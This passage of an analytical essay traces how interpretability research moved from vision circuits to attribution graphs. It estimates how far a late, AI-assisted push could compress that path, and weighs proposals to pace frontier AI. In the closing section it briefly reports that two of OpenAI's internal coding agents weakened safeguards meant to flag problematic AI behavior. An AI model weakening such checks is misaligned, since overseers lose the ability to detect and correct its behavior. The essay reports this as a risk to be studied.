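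On this reading, the mistake about vision models lasted from 2020 to 2026, and more people could probably have caught it much sooner. InceptionV1 and its training photographs were public. By 2020, examining the images that suppress a neuron or retraining the network at different sizes required little computing power and no new theory. Residual connections, the best-known technique for helping deep layers learn, date from 2015. A skeptical team could have searched for a second circuit like the one from cars to dogs and reported that it found none.

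However, the field grew at least tenfold without anyone publishing such a check. Most newcomers assumed superposition and worked on better ways to undo it. The correction to the vision examples came from someone who had helped make the original mistake, although Soares had expected a new generation to replace old framings. Extra people would have helped only if somebody had paid them to test the premise. Some researchers kept studying neurons throughout, and Arora and colleagues had found their small circuits by November 2025.

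The mistake was harder to catch in language models because people did check and got the wrong answer. Cammarata himself had started the OpenAI project that produced the 1.7% figure. The agents that later traced circuits and tested their own explanations did not exist then, and they were probably essential for auditing large samples. But a much smaller sample is enough to distinguish 2% from 90%. A person who looked closely at a hundred neurons in one of the better open models of 2023, including both poles and what each neuron added to the output, might have noticed that something was wrong with the 1.7% figure.

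If Cammarata is wrong about neurons, those in language models would be as mixed as researchers believed in 2022, and readable only at their strongest activations. Researchers would have needed a way to separate features before they could trace circuits in detail, and the years spent on dictionaries would have been part of the shortest route then known. A team that started late and trusted the 2026 results would then lose time by skipping the dictionaries. The group that measured the 23 models has announced a labeling study to test the 90% figure directly.

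## Which steps required which

The five steps came one after another, but not every step depended only on the previous one. The theory of superposition used no technical result from the two steps before it, and attribution graphs drew directly on both the transformer framework and sparse autoencoders. The table has a row for each dependence that a reader might infer from the history.

| Link | Technical need | Motivational need | Other routes | External inputs | Verdict (confidence) |
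|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision circuits → transformer framework | None found | Strong | Dong and colleagues derived the same sum of paths | Transformers | Unnecessary for the formula (high), perhaps necessary for induction heads (low) |
| Vision circuits → theory of superposition | None | Strong | Word-vector researchers had the idea in 2016 | None after about 2012 | Necessary only as motivation (medium) |
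| Transformer framework → theory of superposition | None | Moderate | Vision neurons posed the same puzzle | None after about 2012 | Unnecessary (medium) |
| Theory of superposition → sparse autoencoders | Slight, for making test data | Strong | Yun and colleagues' dictionary for BERT | BERT or a similar model | Unnecessary for the method (high), probably necessary as motivation (medium) |
| Sparse autoencoders → attribution graphs | Strong | Strong | The neuron circuits of 2026 | Capable models, fast processors | Necessary for Anthropic's graphs (high), but not for all circuit tracing (medium) |
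| Transformer framework → attribution graphs | Moderate, for frozen attention and sums of paths | Slight | The transformer's design implies the same mathematics | Transformers | Necessary, but quick to work out again (medium) |

The only strong technical dependence is at the end of the sequence. In most of the other links, earlier work motivated later work, and the best evidence for this is often the researchers' own recollections.

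Neel Nanda, a co-author of the 2021 paper on transformers, said on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that anyone who wants to reverse-engineer a network must first understand what it is as a mathematical object. The earlier work had used image models without attention, so somebody had to do this again for transformers. He considered the framework far more important than the particular circuits in the paper. But he said that some of the paper's techniques had not proved very useful, and that writing out every path through a network leads to a "godawful combinatorial explosion". This fits the last row of the table, since later researchers needed a few of the paper's ideas rather than its whole method.

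People can report what they used more reliably than what they would have done without it. Social habits also affect how researchers give credit. Nanda praised Olah for thinking hard about how to share credit generously, so papers from this group may overstate how much they drew on one another. Stephen Casper complained in 2023 that the same researchers had neglected older work by outsiders. If both are right, the acknowledgments make this line of research look more self-contained than it was.

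### Sixty months

*Zoom In* came out on March 10, 2020, followed by the transformer framework paper on December 22, 2021, the toy models paper on September 14, 2022, and Anthropic's sparse autoencoder paper on October 4, 2023. The two papers on attribution graphs came out on March 27, 2025. The programmer Simon Willison described them in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* as extending the previous year's features. The gaps between these dates are about 21, 9, 13 and 18 months, or just over 60 in total.

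These gaps are poor measures of how long the work had to take. During the first, the vision project was still going on, and *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) returned to the neurons that *Zoom In* had introduced. Olah also left OpenAI for Anthropic, a new company that had to build its own systems for training models. In December 2021 Elhage and colleagues wrote that they had developed the framework "over the last year", so about nine of the 21 months had passed before that work began.

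The later gaps also contain other projects. Between the framework and the toy models, the team studied induction heads in large models and developed SoLU. In the next 13 months they tried to build networks without superposition. Bricken and colleagues spent a long time looking for a simple number to measure whether an autoencoder was working, and never found a satisfactory one. The last gap includes the dictionary of 34 million features, which attribution graphs did not use. Publication can also come long after a result, as with the toy models, which other organizations had replicated before the paper came out.

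Work can also be delayed because the same person has to do two tasks in turn, which is easy to mistake for serial dependence, where the second task uses the first. Olah led the framework project, suggested the toy model, guided the work on dictionaries, and was a main writer of all three papers. Tom Henighan helped run Anthropic's computing cluster in 2021 and led the dictionary project two years later. These papers probably appeared in the order they did partly because a few people could do only so much at once.

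### How early each step could have come

Another way to estimate the necessary time is to ask when the external inputs for each step first existed. The dates below are rough.

| Step | Last input to arrive | Earliest feasible date | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision circuits | Accurate image classifiers such as InceptionV1 | about 2015 | 2020 |
| Transformer framework | Small trained transformers | 2018 | 2021 |
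| Theory of superposition | Wide use of ReLU networks | about 2012 | 2022 |
| Sparse autoencoders on a transformer | BERT | 2018 or 2019 | 2023 |
| Feature circuits with transcoders, small model | GPT-2 | 2019 or 2020 | 2024 |
| Attribution graphs, commercial model | Capable models, fast processors, automatic labels | 2022 or 2023 | 2025 |

Each step came two to ten years after it became feasible. The theory of superposition could have come first, before anyone had built a transformer. Every step except the one in the last row was probably feasible by 2020, when *Zoom In* came out.

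The mathematics of attribution was also available before 2020. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) reviews gradient-based methods from 2015 to 2017 that trace a prediction back to parts of the input. One of these, integrated gradients, is the averaging method that Marks and colleagues later applied to features.

These are the earliest dates at which a team could have taken each step if it already knew what to do. In 2012, for example, nobody had a good reason to train a network with two hidden dimensions on five invented features.

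### The shortest path to attribution graphs

The framework took about 12 months, by its authors' account. The gaps between publications give rough durations of 9 months for the theory, 13 for the dictionaries and 18 for the graphs. All four figures are probably overestimates, since they include time spent on side projects and failed attempts.

If work on every step had started as soon as its requirements allowed, beginning in March 2020 with *Zoom In* already published, the framework and the dictionaries could have been developed at the same time. Graphs require both, and how early they could have appeared depends mostly on the role of the theory of superposition.

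| Role of the theory | Longest chain | Months | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary, and prompted only by the trouble with transformers | Framework, theory, dictionaries, graphs | 12 + 9 + 13 + 18 = 52 | July 2024 |
| Necessary, but *Zoom In* was enough to prompt it | Theory, dictionaries, graphs | 9 + 13 + 18 = 40 | July 2023 |
| Helpful | Dictionaries, graphs | 13 + 18 = 31 | October 2022 |
| A detour | Framework, neuron circuits | 12 + 11 = 23 | February 2022 |

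The last row applies if researchers can trace circuits through ordinary neurons, as Cammarata's hypothesis implies, so it leaves out the dictionaries and the seven months Anthropic spent scaling them up. The remaining 11 months are a guess, because nobody tried this approach in 2021.

The first row is the least likely. *Zoom In* had already named superposition and proposed an explanation for it, so the toy model could have been built before the work on transformers. Choosing between the second and third rows is harder. Yun and colleagues began dictionary learning without the theory, and a team with instructions to persist might have continued without it too. For such a team, waiting nine months for the theory would save time only if it shortened the work on dictionaries by more than nine months. The team could also start both at once.

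The most plausible range is therefore 31 to 40 months, compared with the actual 60. The early finishes are unrealistic for a commercial model, because a team finishing in October 2022 would have had to start building the graphs in April 2021, before suitable models and processors were available. Waiting for external inputs would probably have delayed the result until 2023, even if the theory was helpful but not required, or was a detour.

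Small models had no such limit. None of these steps technically required the vision work, so a team could have started in mid-2018 and had circuits of features in GPT-2 by early 2021, but only if someone had told it which five-year program to carry out. Dunefsky and colleagues published such circuits in 2024.

### When two groups make the same discovery

Much of the evidence that some steps were unnecessary comes from people who reached similar results by other routes. Sociologists have long used such cases to argue about whether discoveries are inevitable. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and natural selection. They concluded that once a culture has the necessary elements, somebody is likely to combine them. In 1961 Robert Merton went further, arguing that multiple discovery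 is the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries made by one person would also have been made by others if the first person had not published.

When researchers independently make the same discovery, it shows that no one of them was indispensable. Comparing what they knew can also help identify which earlier results were necessary, because a result that one of them lacked can't have been. If they all had a result, the comparison doesn't settle whether it was necessary.

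The two autoencoder papers of 2023 were not clearly independent discoveries, because Bricken and colleagues wrote that the toy-model paper had "motivated a parallel investigation" by Cunningham and colleagues. The two papers show that the discovery did not require Anthropic's staff or computers, but they leave open whether it required the toy-model paper's theory. Yun and colleagues worked without that theory, so their paper is better evidence of whether it was needed than the two 2023 papers together. For the transformer framework, the best evidence of this kind comes from Dong and colleagues, who had no plan to reverse-engineer a network.

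Even truly independent discoveries don't show that a discovery was inevitable. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price pointed out that chance alone would produce many of them. If people find ideas at random, and each idea has μ discoverers on average, the probability that exactly k people find a given idea is

P(k) = e^(−μ) μᵏ / k!

If ideas have one discoverer on average, 26% have two or more and 37% have none. A list like Ogburn and Thomas's cannot include the ideas that nobody discovered. The toy model of superposition was one of these undiscovered ideas for about ten years.

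The same formula shows why it means little that nobody else found a result. Interpretability was a small field in 2021, so the average number of discoverers per available discovery may have been far below one. If it was 0.1, then nobody made about 90% of the available discoveries, and about 95% of the rest had only one discoverer. Induction heads had one discoverer, as we would expect in a small field whether or not the vision work was necessary.

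### The lines that led elsewhere

The five steps also look more like a chain now than they did at the time, because people identified them by working backward from attribution graphs. Working backward from a successful result turns up the work that led to it but leaves out what else researchers were trying.

In a February 2023 note on the transformer paper, Olah listed several open directions. Besides superposition, they included the polytope lens, whose proponents questioned whether features are directions, and a search for features in a model's weights using singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into simpler parts. Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer had trained toy models in which each neuron had one meaning, with no loss of performance. Later tests on more realistic tasks suggested that this result, which had looked like a way to avoid the problem,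 was specific to the task they had chosen.

Bereska and Gavves describe two other explanations of mixed neurons that do not involve a shortage of neurons. A network's features might be perpendicular to one another but not line up with its neurons. Or the noise that developers add during training, for instance by randomly switching off some neurons, might lead a network to spread each feature redundantly over several neurons. Researchers who started from either idea would have had less reason to build dictionaries larger than the layer.

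Some of the other lines of research also succeeded. After leaving Anthropic, Nanda led a study of a one-layer transformer that had learned modular addition, in which totals wrap around like the hours on a clock. He found that the network used trigonometric identities, and knowing this let him track how the method formed during training. This was one of the most complete explanations of a trained network at the time, and it needed no dictionary. The five steps omit it only because attribution graphs did not depend on it.

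Because of these other lines, the estimate of 31 to 40 months could be too short or too long. It may be too short because it assumes that the team knows which approach will work. If only one of three approaches works and each takes six months to test, a team that knows which one needs six months, while a team that tests them one at a time in random order needs 12 on average. The real durations include some failed attempts, but only those of teams that eventually succeeded. The estimate may be too long because an abandoned line might have led to a similar tool sooner. The neuron circuits of 2026 suggest that at least one could have.

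Which steps were required also depends on the endpoint chosen. Attribution graphs were the most advanced result of this line of work in 2025, but safety researchers also want other things from interpretability. If the endpoint were, for example, the steering that Anthropic used to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, the shortest path might include none of the five steps.

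## How much a late push could compress

The estimate of 31 to 40 months for the path to attribution graphs comes from overlapping the steps without shortening any of them. A well-funded team might also shorten the steps. The time saved would depend on how much of the work goes faster with more people and computers.

### Sixty months at ten times the speed

Let S be the time a project spends on work that nobody can shorten, P the time it spends on everything else, and k the factor by which extra resources speed up that other work. The whole project then takes

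T = S + P/k

Computer scientists know this relation as Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that extra processors can't speed up the parts of a program that have to run in order. The table applies the law to a 60-month path.

| Serial share | S | P | T if k = 10 | T if k is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 15 months | 45 months | about 20 months | 15 months |
| Half | 30 months | 30 months | 33 months | 30 months |
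| Three quarters | 45 months | 15 months | about 47 months | 45 months |

These shares are illustrative, because nobody has measured the serial share of interpretability research. In these examples, returns fall quickly as k grows. Doubling k again, to 20, saves about two months in the first row and less than one month in the last.

A late push could both overlap the steps and speed them up. If half of the 31 to 40 months is serial and the rest goes ten times faster, the work would take about 17 to 22 months. This estimate is optimistic because it still assumes that the team knows from the start which approach will work.

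The economist Benjamin Jones uses a fuller model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. In his model, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks. The first two correspond roughly to P and k. The simple formula assumes bottlenecks at full strength, since no amount of fast work makes up for the slow work.

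### A ceiling on useful researchers

A funder can't choose k freely. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least make the same things twice, but as Trammell points out, a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing. More researchers help only if they can divide the work, do different parts at the same time and combine the results. Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology". Progress is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology. If a field's tools and organization allow only 200 people to work usefully, hiring 2,000 achieves no more than hiring 200.

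Interpretability has some technology of this kind, such as Gemma Scope's ready-made autoencoders and SAEBench's common tests.

Trammell was mainly interested in what happens once AI systems do AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that better AI would then speed up the research that produces still better AI, and that this feedback could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In Trammell's model, the result also depends on how fast parallelization technology improves:

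- If it keeps up with the growth in research inputs, progress accelerates as in the standard forecast.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell describes two bottlenecks, the serial depth of experiments and coordination. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each run. Coordination is a bottleneck because researchers have to plan work that doesn't overlap and learn from each other's results. AI systems should be easier to coordinate than people, since copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records directly. Trammell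 expects a large one-time gain from this, but still a limit.

In interpretability, the serial depth of experiments seems to have mattered little before 2025. Yun and colleagues trained their dictionary for BERT in two days, and Cunningham and colleagues trained each autoencoder in less than an hour. Even the transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues estimated at 3,800 processor-hours would take under two days on 100 processors if the work divided evenly. About 900 two-day runs would fit one after another in the 60 months, so researchers can't have spent most of that time waiting for a computer to finish.

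Coordination was probably a bigger obstacle, as the overlapping repairs to autoencoders and the reinvention of older methods suggest. Trammell says researchers have barely studied how fast parallelization improves. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and recording when additional agents start mostly duplicating work.

### Do researchers stack?

Soares, whose toy model treats some research as impossible to divide, has also argued that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that a team with four times as many skilled people doesn't finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, anyone with enough vision to lead research starts a new direction instead of joining an existing one. For example, he saw no synergy between the research programs of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center.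 Assistants and administrative support might double one leader's speed. But if every direction would take 30 years of study to succeed, adding leaders would not produce an answer sooner than 30 years after the first one started.

Christiano has doubted that safety research is less parallel than other AI research. The comparison matters because AI research also determines when dangerous AI arrives. Suppose dangerous AI is ten years away at the current pace and adequate interpretability tools are five years away. If automation triples the speed of both, the tools arrive after 20 months and dangerous AI after 40. If it triples the speed of progress toward dangerous AI but makes interpretability research only 1.5 times as fast, both arrive after 40 months.

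Between 2022 and 2025, interpretability researchers combined their efforts fairly well because they shared a framing. Two groups stayed in contact while developing autoencoders, and Anthropic's attribution graphs built on the transcoders of Dunefsky and colleagues. Since then, Nanda, Gao and Cammarata have pursued different research directions, much as Soares would expect.

Safety research may also be somewhat harder to divide than capabilities work, even if Christiano is right about most day-to-day tasks. Developers can measure a model's prediction error, so thousands of people can each tell whether a change helped. Bricken and colleagues had no comparable measure for their autoencoders. Without one, a larger team produces more results that only a few experienced people can judge.

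### Labels, variants and framings

Labeling is the easiest interpretability work to compress. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 12 million features in use. At ten minutes each, labeling them all would take one person about 1,000 years of full-time work, but no label depends on another, so 1,000 people could finish in a year. Language models already do much of this labeling. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei credited automatic labeling with extending the work from finding features to listing what they mean. Money can also speed up the scaling of a known method fairly easily, as the rapid growth of dictionaries after 2023 suggests.

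Trying variants of a method is harder to compress. Researchers can test dozens at once, but they have to find the faults in one round before they can fix them in the next, so money can shorten the rounds more easily than it can remove them. In July 2024, JumpReLU fixed the shrinking of feature activations but produced features that were active on far too many tokens. Smith and colleagues published a repair the following March. A larger team might have noticed the new fault within weeks, but nobody could have repaired it before JumpReLU existed.

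The time it takes to find the right framing, or to notice that the current one is wrong, has shrunk least. The toy model of superposition came about ten years after it was feasible. The field grew tenfold without anyone publishing a check of the original cat-and-car example, and nobody ran DeepMind's comparison with linear probes for about a year after it became possible. These experiments were all quick and needed few resources. Little of this delay was serial in the strict sense, but extra people didn't shorten it because most of them adopted the existing framing along with the tools.

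Amodei similarly wrote that the difficulty of interpreting superposition "blocked progress for a while" and that the recent results on circuits had "opened up many directions in parallel". If Cammarata is right about neurons, a mistaken belief about the models was part of what blocked progress.

A more realistic formula would give each kind of work its own speed-up. Suppose the 60 months split evenly into 20 months of labeling and scaling, 20 of trying variants, and 20 of finding and correcting framings, with speed-ups of 10, 4 and 1.25. The total is then

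20/10 + 20/4 + 20/1.25 = 2 + 5 + 16 = 23 months

These numbers are invented, but with any similar numbers, most of the remaining time is spent on framing. A funder might do better by paying several teams specifically to challenge the field's main assumptions. Nobody has tried this on a large scale in interpretability, so the speed-up is unknown.

### More, faster and wiser workers

Much of the extra labor in a late push would now come from AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that in mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agent labor for every day of human work. A second report followed in November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the figure had risen to 5.7 agent workdays per researcher by October. Without help, agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks handed to them that would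 take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate, rather than from the models.

The averages combine tasks with very different success rates. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, a team of 100 would use about $60 million in a year of 250 working days, which could be within the budget of a large late push.

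In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish how much of their research AI performs. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

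Neither company's figures show how much faster research is going. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. The evidence is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A speed-up of 1.9 would cut 60 months to about 32, but it may not apply to interpretability, where researchers often can't say in advance what a good result would look like.

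AI can speed up research in three ways, each of which affects the formula differently. One is by adding workers, which raises k up to the ceiling in Trammell's model.

**Faster workers** also shorten the serial part. Two people can't share one long train of thought, but a researcher who thinks three times as fast can finish it in a third of the time. If s is that factor, the formula becomes

T = S/s + P/k

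If half of the 60 months is serial work, with k = 10 and s = 3, the project takes 13 months instead of 33. Soares's 25-year chunks would take a little over eight years. But even a very fast thinker has to wait for training runs and for models that don't exist yet.

**Better judgment** reduces the work needed. For example, it might have led researchers to compare autoencoders with linear probes sooner. So far, the evidence that AI can provide this is weaker. OpenAI reported in September that high-level planning was a minimal share of what its agents wrote, and that people still chose the research priorities. It expected the hardest tasks to automate to become the main bottlenecks, as the formula implies. In November, OpenAI's researchers still criticized the agents' judgment. They attributed a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to humans, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent,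 had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last, The Rundown AI reports.

A large number of AI researchers may also all make the same mistake. Trammell notes that the biases of one model's copies are highly correlated, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Suppose a team has a 5% chance each year of noticing that its field's main assumption is wrong. The chance that at least one of ten teams notices in a given year is 40% if they think independently, but still 5% if they think identically. A model that learned about interpretability mostly from papers published between 2022 and 2025 would probably take superposition in neurons for granted, and so would all its copies. Trammell expects developers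 will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones. Until then, a late push could include agents assigned to argue against each premise, though this is probably a weaker test than real disagreement.

This is much easier in mathematics, where errors are easier to detect. In October 2026 OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. A day later it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. Interpretability has no equivalent of a proof checker for determining whether a learned feature or a neuron is the right unit to study. AI may therefore speed up conceptual work in mathematics sooner than in interpretability.

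### Five to ten years, or by 2027

In an April 2025 essay, Amodei said he would "bet strongly" that, on its current trajectory, interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035). He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

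The end of 2027 is about 32 months after the essay. If the goal and the forecast refer to roughly the same ability, Anthropic would have to work about twice as fast as the five-year forecast implies, or almost four times as fast as the ten-year one. With k = 10, that is possible only if the serial share is below about 48% for the five-year forecast, or 19% for the ten-year one. Goals are often more ambitious than forecasts, and this goal may require less than the forecast describes, since a simple probe can detect some problems without anyone understanding the mechanism. Anthropic's interpretability team has since turned to work that should help with safety within 18 months, which fits this narrower reading of the goal.

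Amodei also argued that export controls on chips could give the United States a lead of one or two years over China, and that the US could use part of that lead for interpretability. He said even so short a lead "could mean the difference" between an AI MRI that essentially works and one that doesn't. As evidence, he said that a year earlier researchers could not trace a model's thoughts or identify millions of concepts in it.

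The gaps between the five steps averaged about 15 months, so one or two years would have been enough time for one step and perhaps most of a second. That could matter a great deal if a single step were missing. But the year Amodei praised was productive partly because it followed four years of other work. An extra year would have produced less in 2020, and would also produce less now if the field has to replace one of its main assumptions.

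### A wait of 60 to 90 days

By September 2026 Amodei wanted to create the extra time directly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower growth in capabilities so that risk prevention "has time to keep up". Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable but included speed limits among five principles for legislation. Under these limits, companies would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it in their own AI research.

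Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, which studies how quickly AI might advance, to estimate how long such a wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). The forecast delay is short, about four months, because companies continue their research with their previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

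The shortest gap between two of the five steps was nine months, more than twice as long as a four-month delay. Four months would have been long enough for quick follow-up work, such as Conjecture's first report on autoencoders, which came three months after the toy-model paper. If AI made interpretability research 1.9 times as fast, four months would be equivalent to almost eight months of earlier work, which might be enough to finish a step already in progress. The case for a delay is stronger if AI researchers are much faster by then, since each month would allow more research.

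Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, which Gould and Bostock estimate would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. But the text he quotes bars only research meant to improve future models' capabilities. Safety researchers could therefore use the new model at once, as an assistant and as something to study, two weeks before their colleagues could use it for capabilities research.

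Others want much longer delays. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) quotes an AI Futures Project proposal that only models trained at least nine months earlier should assist AI research. Nine months matches the shortest gap between steps, although a nine-month lag need not delay AI by nine months. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping safety researchers. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

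### The case for waiting

Researchers who start late can study better models, which have abilities that earlier models lacked, such as planning rhymes. They can also avoid some difficulties caused by old designs, if Cammarata's retraining of InceptionV1 is a guide.

Researchers in a late push would also have better tools, mostly paid for by others, because AI companies were going to develop faster processors, stronger language models and coding agents anyway. Agents, for example, can now test descriptions of far more neurons than people could examine by hand. The same amount of money can therefore buy much more research if it is spent late.

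Early work may also turn out to be unnecessary, as the dictionaries for MLP layers may have been. A late team could read about such mistakes and avoid them, and it would know more about which problems occur in advanced systems. If AI researchers also come to think faster and with better judgment, they could shorten even the serial work, which was the original reason for starting early.

### The case for starting early

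But a late team can skip a mistake only if somebody has already made it and found it. By Cammarata's account, that took six years for the first examples of superposition. An early start gives people more time to notice such mistakes by chance or out of curiosity. Early work can also take few resources, as the toy model did. AI systems that do research late will also learn from the published record, so they would have less to work with if little had been published.

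The deadline is also uncertain, and starting too late has very different consequences from starting too early. Suppose a funder plans a push that needs 33 months and starts it 36 months before the expected deadline. If the deadline turns out to be a year earlier, the work finishes nine months late, and by then more money may not help. A funder who starts early and turns out to have more time than expected has wasted some money and perhaps some researchers' careers.

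Waiting for AI labor is also risky because it comes from the kind of system that interpretability is supposed to check. EconoTimes reports that, according to OpenAI, two of the company's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. OpenAI hopes that automated researchers will help with alignment, but warns that safety work may not keep pace and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. People can check some of the agents' work, such as labels that predict a neuron's activity on new text, but they would find it much harder to check an agent's advice against pursuing a whole line of research. Tools that already worked on earlier models would give a late team at least some way to decide which of its AI researchers to trust.
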